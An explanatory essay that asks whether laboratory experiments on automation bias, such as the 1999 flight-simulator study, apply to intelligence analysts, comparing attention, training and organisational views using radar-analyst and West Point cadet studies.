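# Do laboratory experiments on automation bias apply to professional intelligence analysts?

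## What automation bias is and how laboratories measure it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, without checking adequately for oneself. Psychologists began studying it in the 1990s, when airliners had come to depend on computers for navigation, fuel calculation and fault detection, and researchers suspected that systems meant to remove human error were causing new kinds of error. The concern has since spread to other fields, including policing, immigration, welfare benefits and the armed forces, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Even unsophisticated systems can be involved. In the British Post Office scandal, one of the brief's cases, a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of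 736 sub-postmasters, despite substantial evidence that the system was at fault.

Intelligence analysis is harder to judge. An analyst may work with software that marks vehicles in a satellite image, ranks intercepted messages by likely importance or condenses a hundred reports into a page. If analysts rely on such software as heavily as people do in experiments, having them review its output protects against its errors less than it appears to. But most of the experiments used students or members of the public, on short tasks with little at stake. Analysts are trained, have their work reviewed and can lose their careers over an error, and some of the people they study are trying to deceive them.

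### Errors that people make with a decision aid

A decision aid is any system that marks, ranks or summarises information, or makes recommendations, for a person who then decides. People can err by relying on an aid too much or too little.

A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice. For example, software marks a shape in a satellite picture as a missile launcher and the analyst reports a launcher, although another picture on file from the same morning shows that it is a fuel lorry. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it. If the software marks nothing in forty pictures of a naval port, the analyst may move on and fail to report a submarine at the far pier. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting machine advice that should have been followed. After a week of false alarms, an analyst might dismiss a mark on what turns out to be a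 new tunnel entrance. Kahn and colleagues' study of the US Navy's AEGIS combat system also includes an example of algorithm aversion, in which a bias against the automation caused harm.

The word "adequate" in the definition means that an analyst who agrees with the software is judged by whether she examined the picture first, not by whether they were both right. Counting an analyst's errors reveals unexamined agreement only when the software was wrong, so experimenters have to plant software errors instead of waiting for them.

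People can also make the same commission error for different reasons. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on several years of such experiments, Skitka distinguishes people who never look for other evidence from people who see it and discount it because it conflicts with the machine's output. An analyst might never open the second picture, or she might open it, see a lorry, and decide that the software must have detected something she cannot see. A layout that showed her the contrary evidence would help in the first case but do little in the second.

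### The flight-simulator experiment of 1999

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999 in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*. Aviation Today, a trade publication, reported the main results. The first study in Skitka's NASA report has the same sample size, task and error rates, and the report describes the procedure in detail.

Eighty undergraduates took part for course credit, each alone in a cubicle with a joystick, a box of buttons and a screen divided into quarters. In one quarter they had to continuously keep a symbol lined up with a moving circle, which took most of their attention. Another quarter showed a map, and whenever their aircraft passed a coloured triangle they had to press the button of that colour. A third showed gauges that occasionally drifted into a red zone. The student then had to press the matching button,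 or a reset button if three gauges went red together. If the student did not respond, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. After two practice runs, the students flew eight simulated flights of eight minutes and twenty seconds each, with 100 events in all that needed attention.

For half of the students, the last quarter of the screen showed an "automated monitoring aid" that announced events and recommended what to do. The other half flew without it. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid could miss events and give wrong directions, and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed on twelve events. On six it displayed nothing when the student should have acted, and on the other six it recommended an action that the gauges or the map contradicted. The same small screen showed everything a student needed to catch each failure.

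The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while the unaided students missed 0.18 of the same six (3 per cent). (Skitka's discussion at one point gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65 per cent, but a mean of 2.44 misses works out to 59 per cent.) The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six false directions, or 65 per cent. Only one student followed none, and 23 per cent followed all six.

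The 41 per cent miss rate means very little without the unaided group for comparison. The task could have been too hard, the gauges badly drawn, or the students bored after watching a screen for over an hour. But the unaided students managed the same joystick and watched the same gauges for just as long, and they caught nearly everything. The 38-point difference between the groups is therefore due to the presence of the aid. The result is called a bias because the errors tend to follow the machine's output and largely disappear when the aid is removed.

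The 65 per cent figure cannot be compared with a rate for unaided students, who received no false prompts to follow, so Skitka offers it only as a descriptive baseline. The responses were plainly errors, because every aided student recalled afterwards that the gauges were accurate. It is less clear how much of the error came from automation in particular. The students might have followed the same wrong instructions just as often from a human co-pilot, and the experiment had no condition to test this.

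Aided students still did better overall, making 88.67 correct responses over the 100 events against 83.68 for unaided students. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly (83.03 against 71.85) and lost about six on the 12 that it got wrong. The benefit depends on how often the aid fails. If the students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, the gain would have disappeared once it failed on roughly one event in five. That figure is only a rough guide, because they would probably have grown warier by then.

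The students also did not think the aid was infallible. On average, they estimated that it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of .44) and more commission errors (.66). That analysis included only 39 students, and they filled in the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had noticed themselves doing.

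Laboratories still build on this kind of design. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated drone collision-avoidance task to compare the effects of an aid's misses and false alarms, because earlier work had suggested that people react differently to them.

### The over-reliance rate, sensitivity and the response criterion

Many experiments can be summarized by the over-reliance rate, which is the share of wrong-advice trials in which the person ends with the machine's wrong answer. A wrong-advice trial is a single experimental decision in which the decision aid is wrong. The students' over-reliance rate was 65 per cent on false directions, 41 per cent on unannounced events, and 53 per cent over all twelve failures.

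The rate is easy to misread because, when the task is hard, it counts some people as over-reliant who would have reached the same wrong answer unaided. This hardly mattered for the students, whose gauges were easy to read, but it would matter a great deal with a blurred radar picture. A person who ignores the aid altogether also scores a perfect zero, despite losing all of its good advice. To interpret the rate, readers also need the unaided error rate and a record of what people did when the aid was right.

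For work that consists of telling targets from non-targets, signal detection theory offers a finer instrument. The theory treats each decision as a comparison. The picture produces some strength of evidence in the analyst's mind, and she says "target" if that strength passes a threshold she has set. A hit is saying "target" when there is one, and a false alarm is saying it when there is none. As Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain, both rates depend on two separate things: how well the person can tell targets from non-targets, and how readily she says "target". The first is sensitivity, written d′, and the second is the response criterion, written c:

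d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard-deviation units on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about +1 and 16 per cent about −1. A person with a d′ of 0 cannot tell targets from non-targets, and a higher d′ means that she can tell them apart better. A c of 0 means that she favours neither answer. A negative c means that she needs little evidence to say "target", and a positive c means that she needs a lot.

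In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, the hit rate is 93.32 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 30.85 per cent. These convert to z-scores of 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.0, and c is −½(1.5 − 0.5) = −0.5. A person with these scores discriminates fairly well and is somewhat quick to say yes.

Simple accuracy mixes sensitivity (d′) with response bias (c). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example from a memory test that applies equally well to two image analysts. One finds 84 per cent of the targets and raises false alarms on 16 per cent of the empty pictures. The other finds 98 per cent and raises false alarms on 50 per cent. Both have a d′ of about 2.0, so they are about equally good at telling targets from empty pictures, but c is 0 for the first and about −1 for the second, who reports targets more readily. With equal numbers of both kinds of picture, the first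 is right 84 per cent of the time and the second 74 per cent, so a supervisor who looked only at accuracy might wrongly conclude that the second is less able to tell them apart. The second may be the better one to have on shift if missing a launcher is much worse than wasting an hour.

Automation bias can change either c or d′. Suppose an analyst demands less evidence where the software has placed a mark and more where it has not. Her c falls at the marked spots, so she accepts more false marks, and it rises everywhere else, so she misses more of what the software missed. Her ability to distinguish a launcher from other objects, d′, has not changed. If she instead stops examining the picture, she has poorer evidence and d′ falls. The two problems need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually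 because their criterion has moved. Remedies for a changed criterion would fail if the cause were declining sensitivity.

d′ is independent of the criterion only if the evidence for targets and the evidence for non-targets are both normally distributed with the same spread. Researchers cannot check this from yes-or-no answers, so they need participants to rate their confidence. A hit rate of exactly 0 or 100 per cent also has no finite z, which is a problem when each person sees only a few wrong-advice trials.

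### What an intelligence analyst does

An intelligence analyst turns collected material into a judgement that someone else will act on. The process is broadly similar across agencies. Far more material arrives than anyone can read closely, including images, intercepted communications, reports from human sources and foreign news. The analyst, who usually covers a particular country, weapon or armed group, selects what is relevant to a question that a commander or policymaker has asked or should be asking. She judges how credible each item is, compares it with what she already knows, considers other explanations and drafts a report that states her conclusion and how confident she is in it. Colleagues and supervisors then review the draft, using formal written standards in the United States, and may send it back several times before it goes out.

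A decision aid can be used at any of these steps, and an early error may be hard to see later. If a ranking system puts the crucial message on page nine of the results and the analyst misses it, the reviewer sees a draft with nothing visibly missing.

Image analysts interpret satellite, aerial or radar pictures. They find, identify, count and measure objects, and compare new pictures with earlier ones. The typical aid draws boxes around things it has classified as aircraft or launchers, or highlights what has changed. All-source analysts combine image analysts' reports with intercepts, human reporting and public information to answer broader questions, such as whether a government is preparing for war. Their aids are more likely to search, translate and summarise.

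Methods developed for tasks with buttons and gauges fit image analysis much better than all-source work. An image analyst makes many decisions that have a definite answer, such as whether a launcher stood in a clearing, so hits, false alarms, d′ and c all apply fairly naturally. Whether a government intended to invade is a single question that may have no settled answer for years, and a leader can change his mind after the report has gone out. A language model's summary can also be wrong in emphasis alone, with no false statement for the analyst to accept or reject.

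### What it means for a result to transfer

Transfer here means that a laboratory result holds for working analysts. A result can transfer in direction, size or mechanism, and it can transfer in one of these ways without the others. Suppose that analysts with an aid missed 12 per cent of some class of event and analysts without it missed 8 per cent (the numbers are invented). The students' result would have transferred in direction, since the aid made people miss more, but not in size, since the difference is 4 percentage points rather than 38. If the analysts missed events because a deadline left no time to look, while the students had stopped bothering to look, the mechanism would differ even though the direction was the same.

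Methodologists call the general problem external validity. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, insist that the term makes sense only relative to a stated target, because no experiment is valid for everywhere. They write the effect that an experiment measures as

E<sub>P</sub>[Y(T=1, c) − Y(T=0, c)]

where P is the group of people studied, T is the treatment (1 if present, 0 if absent), Y is the outcome and c is the setting, a different c from the response criterion. In the flight simulator T is the monitoring aid and Y the number of missed events, so the effect is 2.44 − 0.18 = 2.26 missed events out of six. The quantity an intelligence agency would want has the same form with every element replaced:

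E<sub>P∗</sub>[Y∗(T∗=1, c∗) − Y∗(T∗=0, c∗)]

The four replacements are the four ways in which a study can differ from its target.

| | Flight-simulator experiment | Intelligence analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People | Undergraduates with a few minutes' practice | Professionals with training and experience in their subject |
| Treatment | Short prompts, beside gauges that were always right | Marks, rankings and summaries, often with no infallible source to check them against |
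| Outcome | A button press, scored at once | A written judgement, whose truth may emerge late or never |
| Setting | Alone in a cubicle for about an hour | An agency with deadlines, reviewers, adversaries and careers |

Generalizing the size of an effect requires strong assumptions about any differences in people, treatments, outcomes or settings. Generalizing only its sign, or direction, requires much weaker assumptions, and Egami and Hartman recommend this as a practical compromise when the size can't be generalized. A good way to test the sign is to vary these elements deliberately and check whether the effect stays in the same direction. The sign may be enough for a theory of why people over-rely on automation, but an agency deciding whether to buy a detection system also needs the size, because it must weigh the errors the system causes against those it prevents.

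If a study includes both novices and experienced workers, a statistician can adjust for differences between people by estimating the effect for each group and reweighting the results to match the workforce of interest. An experiment with Israeli image analysts goes further by recruiting people from the profession. Reweighting cannot correct for features of the setting that never vary within a study. No student in the simulator stood to lose a job over a missed gauge, for example, so the data cannot show what effect that prospect would have had, however many students take part. Egami and Hartman propose identifying the features through which a setting changes an effect, then assuming that the effect is the same wherever those features are the same. Randomisation cannot guarantee that assumption, which has to rest on knowledge of the setting. For intelligence agencies, most of that knowledge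 is not public.

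## Three views on whether the results apply to analysts

Little about intelligence analysts' working conditions is public, so anyone applying the laboratory results to them has to judge which differences between the two settings matter. The attention view is that the results transfer, because over-reliance comes from how people divide their attention, and analysts divide theirs much as everyone else does. The training view is that experiments with the public overstate the danger for people who have learned what automated systems can and cannot do. The organisation view is that laboratory rates are weak evidence either way, because which errors arise and who checks for them depend on an agency's procedures and adversaries.

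The research behind these views mostly concerns pilots, students and cadets, and most of the researchers did not extend their findings to intelligence analysts.

### The attention view

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey set out the standard version of this view in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review that brought together research on complacency and on automation bias. The complacency studies had looked at people who supervise an automated system and fail to notice when it malfunctions, while the automation bias studies had looked at people who take advice from a decision aid. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

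Their model starts with a person's readiness to give a machine less attention than it needs, which they call complacency potential. This readiness grows when the machine has been reliable and consistent, and some people's attitudes to technology increase it further. Once the person starts work, it combines with competing tasks and her own state, such as tiredness, to draw her attention away from the raw information behind the machine's output. She checks fewer sources, or looks at a source without taking in what it shows. This does no harm unless the machine is wrong, in which case she makes an omission or commission error.

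When an analyst skips a check and nothing goes wrong, she learns that skipping it did no harm and checks less the next time, whereas noticing a machine's failure makes her trust it less and check more. With a good machine, she skips checks without consequence far more often than she notices failures. Suppose that software errs on 5 of every 1,000 pictures and she checks one picture in five (the numbers are invented). On average, she will discover one error per 1,000 pictures and miss the other four, with no sign that she should have looked.

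Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that complacency and automation bias appear in experts as well as novices. In their view, simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. If they are right, an analyst's experience offers limited protection against either.

Parts of her job might even make matters worse. According to the review, complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one, and intelligence agencies tend to adopt AI when their people are already overloaded. In *The Devil You Don't Know*, a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) writes that demands on American intelligence have outpaced its capacity for decades. Agencies collect more data and face stronger rivals, but their budgets have not kept up, so they have increasingly turned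 to AI to fill the gap. Analysts also get poor feedback. An analyst who accepts a false mark may not find out for years, whereas a pilot who follows a bad instruction may find out within minutes. She therefore seldom gets the experience that would make her more careful.

This is a good reason to think that the laboratory results apply to analysts in direction and mechanism, but a much weaker reason to think that the effect is the same size. Training does not prevent automation bias, but trained people could still show half as much of it. The training in such experiments is also usually a briefing or some practice sessions, which are a poor substitute for years in a profession. The model also implies that an analyst with one picture to examine and plenty of time should be much less prone to error than a student handling a joystick and a map at the same time.

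### The training view

The best evidence for the training view comes from Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, who found that cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point followed an algorithm's wrong advice less than half as often as members of the public of similar age and education. (Lauren Kahn was also the lead author of the Georgetown brief on automation bias.)

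They did not take this result for granted, and gave several reasons why officers might be more prone to automation bias than civilians. Officers under pressure to decide quickly could delegate to systems they know make errors. Those who are acutely aware of their own limits might rely too heavily on a machine that is supposed to be more accurate. The average officer may also know too little about AI to understand its risks.

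On the other side, West Point teaches all its cadets, including English majors, about military technology and decision-making, and how to work with AI. Cadets can also expect to use AI in combat, so they have a strong reason to learn where it fails.

This education is supposed to produce calibrated trust, meaning that a person's expectation of a system's accuracy matches its real accuracy. Suppose software correctly identifies 98 per cent of aircraft on open runways but only 60 per cent of those under camouflage netting. A calibrated analyst accepts most of the runway identifications after a brief look and examines every one under netting. An analyst with uncalibrated trust gets used to the software's accuracy on runways and gives the identifications under netting the same brief look.

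Kahn and colleagues see signs that the cadets calibrated their trust in the adviser. Cadets were more willing to change their answer when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested than when they heard it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference. The comparison group barely distinguished between extensively tested advisers and those still in testing. The cadets were also more enthusiastic than the public about the uses of AI, but more doubtful that it is more accurate than people.

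The evidence about testing is weaker than it looks, because the experimenters decided at random whether each piece of advice was right. An adviser described as well tested was therefore no more accurate than the other. The cadets responded to a claim about accuracy, which is sensible when the claim is true, but an analyst in an agency would need some way to tell whether it is true.

Even on the training view, a little training may not help. An earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias follows a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets began further along this curve, closer to accurate calibration. If so, a one-day course on a new tool might do an analyst more harm than good.

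Supporters of the attention and training views also interpret the same finding differently. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Parasuraman and Manzey's model predicts this, because people learn to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. Kahn and colleagues cite it as a reason to see automation bias as primarily a matter of human factors and training. Both interpretations could be correct if education can teach people to keep checking a machine that is almost always right. But that is hard to teach, and a short survey experiment is a poor test of whether education can do it.

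Kahn and colleagues write that they cannot prove that training caused the difference, and their experiment could not detect omission errors. They had predicted that cadets would show less algorithm aversion than the public, but the cadets rejected correct advice about as often, so whatever protects people from bad advice may do nothing to help them accept good advice. As a historical example, they cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's AEGIS system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

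Applied to analysts, the view must also assume that they treat the software as one more source that may be wrong. Cadets study AI as part of their education, whereas analysts are trained mainly to weigh sources and consider other explanations. That training should help only if analysts apply it to the software, and an analyst who thinks of the software as part of her equipment, like the screen, may never do so.

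### The organisation view

Kahn and colleagues also give an argument for the organisation view, as a caveat to their own result. If standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, bad decisions can follow even though no individual has shown automation bias. The fault then lies with the senior officers responsible for the procedures. Kahn and colleagues credit a similar point to a 2025 article by Dorsey and Bo on AI in military targeting.

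Kahn and colleagues illustrate this with Lavender, a system that Israel's military has used in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. Early reports said that operators had seconds to decide on each target. Relying on later reporting in the *Washington Post*, Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and say that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. In signal detection terms, the commanders had largely chosen the response criterion before any operator saw a name, so an experiment on individual operators would miss the most important decision.

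Organisations also decide how many people check the software's output. Before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, with only twenty personnel. Kahn and colleagues compare its performance to that of a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than two thousand support staff. The smaller team may well make fewer mistakes overall, but it has far fewer people to notice the software's mistakes.

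Hood, who worked at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, comes at the issue from the design of the tools. He argues that managers who bring AI into existing work should measure how well people and the AI perform together, as well as how often the AI is wrong on its own. He ran two sets of experiments, and several of the results depended on how the software presented its advice:

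- People who judged themselves non-experts accepted significantly more recommendations when the format changed each time. Their answers to a later survey suggest that they did so as a conscious choice.
- Experienced professionals were more accurate when the software gave them more explanation, but those who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms.
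- Experienced professionals were also more accurate when they could choose how much explanation they received, whichever level they chose, and they disliked the AI less.
- Participants who received more explanation reported relying more on the AI, but they had not in fact done so.

These results make a single over-reliance rate for analysts hard to justify, because a change of format can alter how often people accept advice. The last result also suggests that an agency can't find out how much its analysts depend on a tool by asking them. But Hood's evidence also comes from controlled experiments, and he uses it to advise managers. He therefore supports the claim that rates depend on the working arrangement, but not the stronger claim that agencies can learn little from experiments.

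The argument about adversaries is independent of these studies. In the flight simulator, the experimenters chose the aid's errors, and nobody gained from the students' mistakes. An adversary who knows what a detection system looks for can build decoy launchers that the system will mark, or disguise real ones so that it misses them. Software that errs on 2 per cent of ordinary pictures might err on most pictures of a site an adversary has prepared, and those may be the pictures that matter most.

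A simple calculation shows how much of the problem this leaves outside the laboratory. For one kind of machine error, the expected number that end up in finished reports is

errors in reports = m × a × r

where m is the number of errors the machine makes, a is the share of them that analysts accept, and r is the share of accepted errors that reviewers miss. If the machine makes 20 errors, analysts accept 40 per cent and reviewers miss half, 4 errors get through (these numbers are also invented). If an adversary raises the machine's errors to 60, 12 get through, although the analysts are exactly as careful as before. Most laboratory experiments estimate only a.

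The organisation view goes too far if it dismisses laboratory experiments altogether. In the same formula, halving a halves the number of errors in reports, whatever the values of m and r. To claim that laboratory results are nearly useless, defenders of this view have to argue that a varies so much with procedures, formats and kinds of deception that its value in one setting is no guide to its value in another. Hood's experiments give some evidence that a varies with format, but they do not show that it varies that much.

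### The experimenters' defence

Experimental psychologists have long faced the complaint that their results do not hold outside the laboratory. In *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), Douglas Mook replied that critics often fault experiments for failing to do something the experimenters never attempted. An experimenter may want to test a theory's prediction about what ought to happen in the laboratory, or to show "what can occur, even if it rarely does". Neither purpose requires a sample that resembles the population or a room that resembles a workplace. Mitchell (2012) lists this kind of reply among the usual responses to doubts about external validity, along with field studies that test whether the same causal relation holds outside the laboratory.

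By this standard, the flight-simulator experiment succeeded, because it showed that an aid can cause omission errors. Readers would be wrong to treat its 41 per cent miss rate as an estimate for an intelligence agency, but their mistake would not be a flaw in the experiment.

Mook also argued that an artificial setting can sometimes make a generalisation stronger. In the simulator, checking the gauges took only a glance. If people skip checks that easy, they might also skip the harder ones that analysts face. However, the students had almost nothing at stake, so they had less reason to check. That difference weakens the generalisation to analysts, so the argument is suggestive at best.

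His defence helps the attention view most, because that view is mainly a claim about a mechanism. But it does not show that the mechanism operates in analysts, since something that can occur in students may be rare among people with different habits and incentives. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), an article on experiments about aggression, treats generalisation as an empirical question and argues that it depends more on the meaning participants give to the setting and their own actions than on how realistic the setting looks. Whether participants regard checking as their own job might therefore matter more than whether they sit at a replica of an analyst's workstation.

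### Where the views make different predictions

The views differ on whether training helps, how much the task matters, what deception changes, whether review catches the errors, and whether personal consequences make people careful. The entries on training under the first two views, and the entry on review under the attention view, closely follow the researchers' claims. Most of the other entries are inferences from the reasoning behind each view.

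| Question | Attention view | Training view | Organisation view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Analysts over-rely too, and briefings or practice do not prevent it | Analysts who understand AI's limits over-rely less, though they may still reject good advice | Training has little effect where procedures or deadlines push analysts to accept the output |
| Task | Over-reliance rises with competing tasks and with an aid that is nearly always right | Trained people keep their advantage on realistic tasks if they know how accurate the aid is | The rate varies with the format, the staffing and the other sources available |
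| Deception | An analyst who has stopped looking misses a decoy as easily as an ordinary software error | Analysts who expect deception check more where the software is easy to fool | Adversaries choose the errors, so rates measured on ordinary errors are a poor guide |
| Review | Reviewers who see the same output relax their checks too | Reviewers with the right training catch many of the errors | Results depend on whether reviewers see the original material or only the draft |
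| Consequences | Fear of blame helps only if it changes what a busy analyst looks at | People who expect to answer for serious errors learn the system's limits | Analysts become careful about whatever the agency punishes, which may be overruling the machine |

The attention and training views are easier to test than the organisation view. If experienced analysts accepted wrong advice as often as students did on the same task, that would be strong evidence against the training view. If they almost never accepted it, even when busy and using a very reliable aid, that would be strong evidence against the attention view. Either result is consistent with the organisation view, which predicts that rates vary. That view would be much less plausible if analysts with very different procedures and different tools accepted wrong advice at about the same rate.

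## Whether trained people over-rely less than students and the public

To test directly whether trained people over-rely less, researchers would give working analysts and students the same pictures, with the same machine errors planted in them, and count how often each group accepted the errors. The closest studies fall short of that. Israeli researchers tested real image analysts but no novices. American researchers compared the public with trained cadets, not working analysts. French researchers compared student pilots with operational aircrew, but on a task that had no right answers. The results suggest that trained people take notice of how accurate a machine is supposed to be, but they are much weaker evidence that trained people catch more of its mistakes.

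### Israeli radar analysts

*The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment with twelve expert image analysts from the Israeli Air Force. The analysts specialised in synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes. These pictures do not look like photographs and are hard to interpret, so the task drew on a skill that most students would not have.

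Each picture contained between 10 and 18 objects, some targets and some distractors, and the researchers arranged the targets according to common combat doctrine. Analysts clicked on every object they took for a target. In half of the blocks of pictures, red rectangles marked the objects that a simulated recognition system had picked out, and the researchers told the analysts how reliable the system was. Its reliability, the share of marked objects that were targets, was 80, 50 or 33 per cent, depending on the block. Every marked block had an unmarked partner made of mirror images, so the analysts' unaided performance on equivalent scenes provided the baseline.

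| Stated reliability | Hits, unaided | Hits, aided | False alarms, unaided | False alarms, aided | c, unaided | c, aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57.6% | 71.0% | 17.7% | 27.3% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 69.1% | 68.6% | 23.6% | 23.3% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 33% | 65.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 20.8% | 0.12 | 0.38 |

Setter and colleagues report the hit and false-alarm rates, and the values of c are calculated from them with the formula given earlier. In the 80 per cent block, for example, the unaided hit rate has a z-score of 0.19 and the unaided false-alarm rate has a z-score of −0.93, so c is −½(0.19 − 0.93) = 0.37. With the markings, the z-scores are 0.55 and −0.60, so c is 0.03.

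The analysts adjusted their judgments to the system's stated reliability. When told that it was right four times in five, they needed less evidence to call something a target, so they found more targets and raised more false alarms. When told that it was wrong two times in three, they needed more evidence than when they worked without it. At a stated reliability of 50 per cent, the system's markings made almost no difference. The effect on targets found was statistically clear, but the effect on false alarms was borderline (p ≈ 0.051).

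Much of this may have been good judgement. If fewer than 80 per cent of the objects in a picture were targets, a rectangle from the best system was evidence that the object inside it was a target. Setter and colleagues regard the shift as useful for this reason. They suggest that a system should report its confidence in each object separately, so that analysts can be lenient with the rectangles most likely to be right and strict with the rest.

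But the analysts were still influenced by a system they knew was poor. They could have ignored the 33 per cent system and done as well as they did alone, but they found 52 per cent of the targets with it and 66 per cent without it. Their false alarms fell by only five percentage points. Either they missed real targets because the system had not marked them, or they distrusted it so much that they rejected some of its correct marks.

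The published results cannot show whether analysts clicked on every rectangle or examined every object by a slightly easier standard. Setter and colleagues counted hits and false alarms over all the objects in a picture, without separating marked objects from unmarked ones, and either behaviour could have produced the same totals. The experiment therefore gives no over-reliance rate to compare with the 65 per cent of false directions that students followed in the flight simulator.

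Its evidence on sensitivity is also less clear than it seems. Setter and colleagues found no reliable effect of stated reliability on the change in d′, and they concluded that the markings had altered the analysts' criterion and not their ability to identify targets. However, their d′ figures contain a mistake. For the 80 per cent system, they report a d′ of 1.789 with markings and 1.581 without, but a difference of −0.208. Their other differences are aided minus unaided, which would make this one +0.208. The same reversal occurs at the other two reliability levels, so either the signs or the column labels are reversed. The markings slightly improved discrimination at 80 and 33 per cent if the error is in the signs, and slightly harmed it if the error is in the labels.

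Recalculating d′ from the average hit and false-alarm rates does not resolve this. It gives a negligible gain at 80 per cent reliability (from 1.12 to 1.16) and a loss at 33 per cent (from 1.06 to 0.87), which fits neither interpretation, although d′ calculated from average rates may differ from the average of the analysts' individual d′ values. The statistical test could also detect only changes in d′ that varied with reliability, so it would have missed a drop caused by the markings if that drop was the same at all three levels. The analysts' criterion clearly shifted, but they may also have been looking less carefully.

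Twelve people is a small sample, and the unaided hit rates varied by 11.5 points between blocks, almost as much as the largest effect of the markings. The mirror images control for differences in picture difficulty but not for chance. It helps that the aided blocks are also in the expected order when compared only with one another, with c rising from 0.03 to 0.12 to 0.38 as the stated reliability falls.

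### Air Force volunteers on a similar task

American military laboratories have also studied how people read radar pictures with a machine's help, but their participants were not necessarily image analysts. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) tested twelve volunteers from organisations at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. None had operational experience with radar, though nine had taken part in earlier experiments with such pictures. The other three were new to the task.

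The volunteers had to find a Scud missile launcher in each picture. Every picture also contained a lorry with some of the same features and a communications van. The volunteers saw 180 pictures, each with four white boxes placed by detection software, and the same 180 pictures without boxes. In a third of the pictures with boxes, all four boxes were on background. In the others, one of the boxes was on the launcher. The volunteers clicked where they thought the launcher was and rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

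Overall, accuracy was 79 per cent and d′ was 1.8 both with and without the boxes, but the boxes made people more confident. In the most cluttered scenes, average confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8 while accuracy went from 63 to 62 per cent. Counting wrong answers would miss this kind of over-reliance, which could matter a good deal in intelligence work because analysts have to tell their readers how sure they are.

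When all four boxes were false, accuracy was 71 per cent, and See and colleagues concluded that this was worse than having no help. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 71 per cent comes from the 60 pictures in which the software had missed every vehicle, while the 79 per cent comes from all 180 pictures without boxes. Pictures that defeat software may be harder for people too. Something besides the quality of the boxes must also have affected accuracy, because on open ground people were right 100 per cent of the time when all the boxes were false and only 86 per cent of the time when all three vehicles had boxes. Perhaps the sets of pictures differed in difficulty, or perhaps a box around the lorry led people to choose it. Comparing the 60 falsely marked pictures with the same 60 unmarked would have ruled out a difference in difficulty, and Setter and colleagues' mirror images served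 this purpose in the Israeli experiment.

The two experiments also cannot replace a direct comparison of experts and novices, because their tasks differed. The Israeli analysts could mark as many objects as they liked, so they could mark more or fewer as their standard for marking an object changed. The American volunteers had to choose one spot in every picture, so a looser standard could not lead to extra marks.

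See and colleagues also review a series of earlier American studies, which mostly found that a good aid helps. In a 1986 study by Jauer and colleagues, people designated 67 per cent of targets correctly without help. They did no better with software that added three false marks to each picture, but reached 90 per cent when it added one and 93 per cent when it added none. These studies are useful evidence on how accurate an aid has to be. But See and colleagues describe the people in them only as observers, operators or participants, so the studies don't show whether training protects anyone from an aid's errors.

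### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues compared trained and untrained people on the same task, which the radar studies did not do. The untrained group was 702 participants from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same experiment to the trained group, West Point cadets enrolled in a compulsory course on international relations. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed it, for a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the course points.

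Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback. In the ten scored rounds that followed, five easier and five harder, they had 7 or 10 seconds to look, and parts of the aircraft were hidden. After giving a first answer, they usually received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. In some rounds they were told that the team could not be reached, and their first answer stood.

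Kahn and colleagues counted automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to verify the advice. In those rounds, the public switched to an algorithm's wrong answer in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Kahn and colleagues also report 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets, which are easy to confuse with the first pair of figures.

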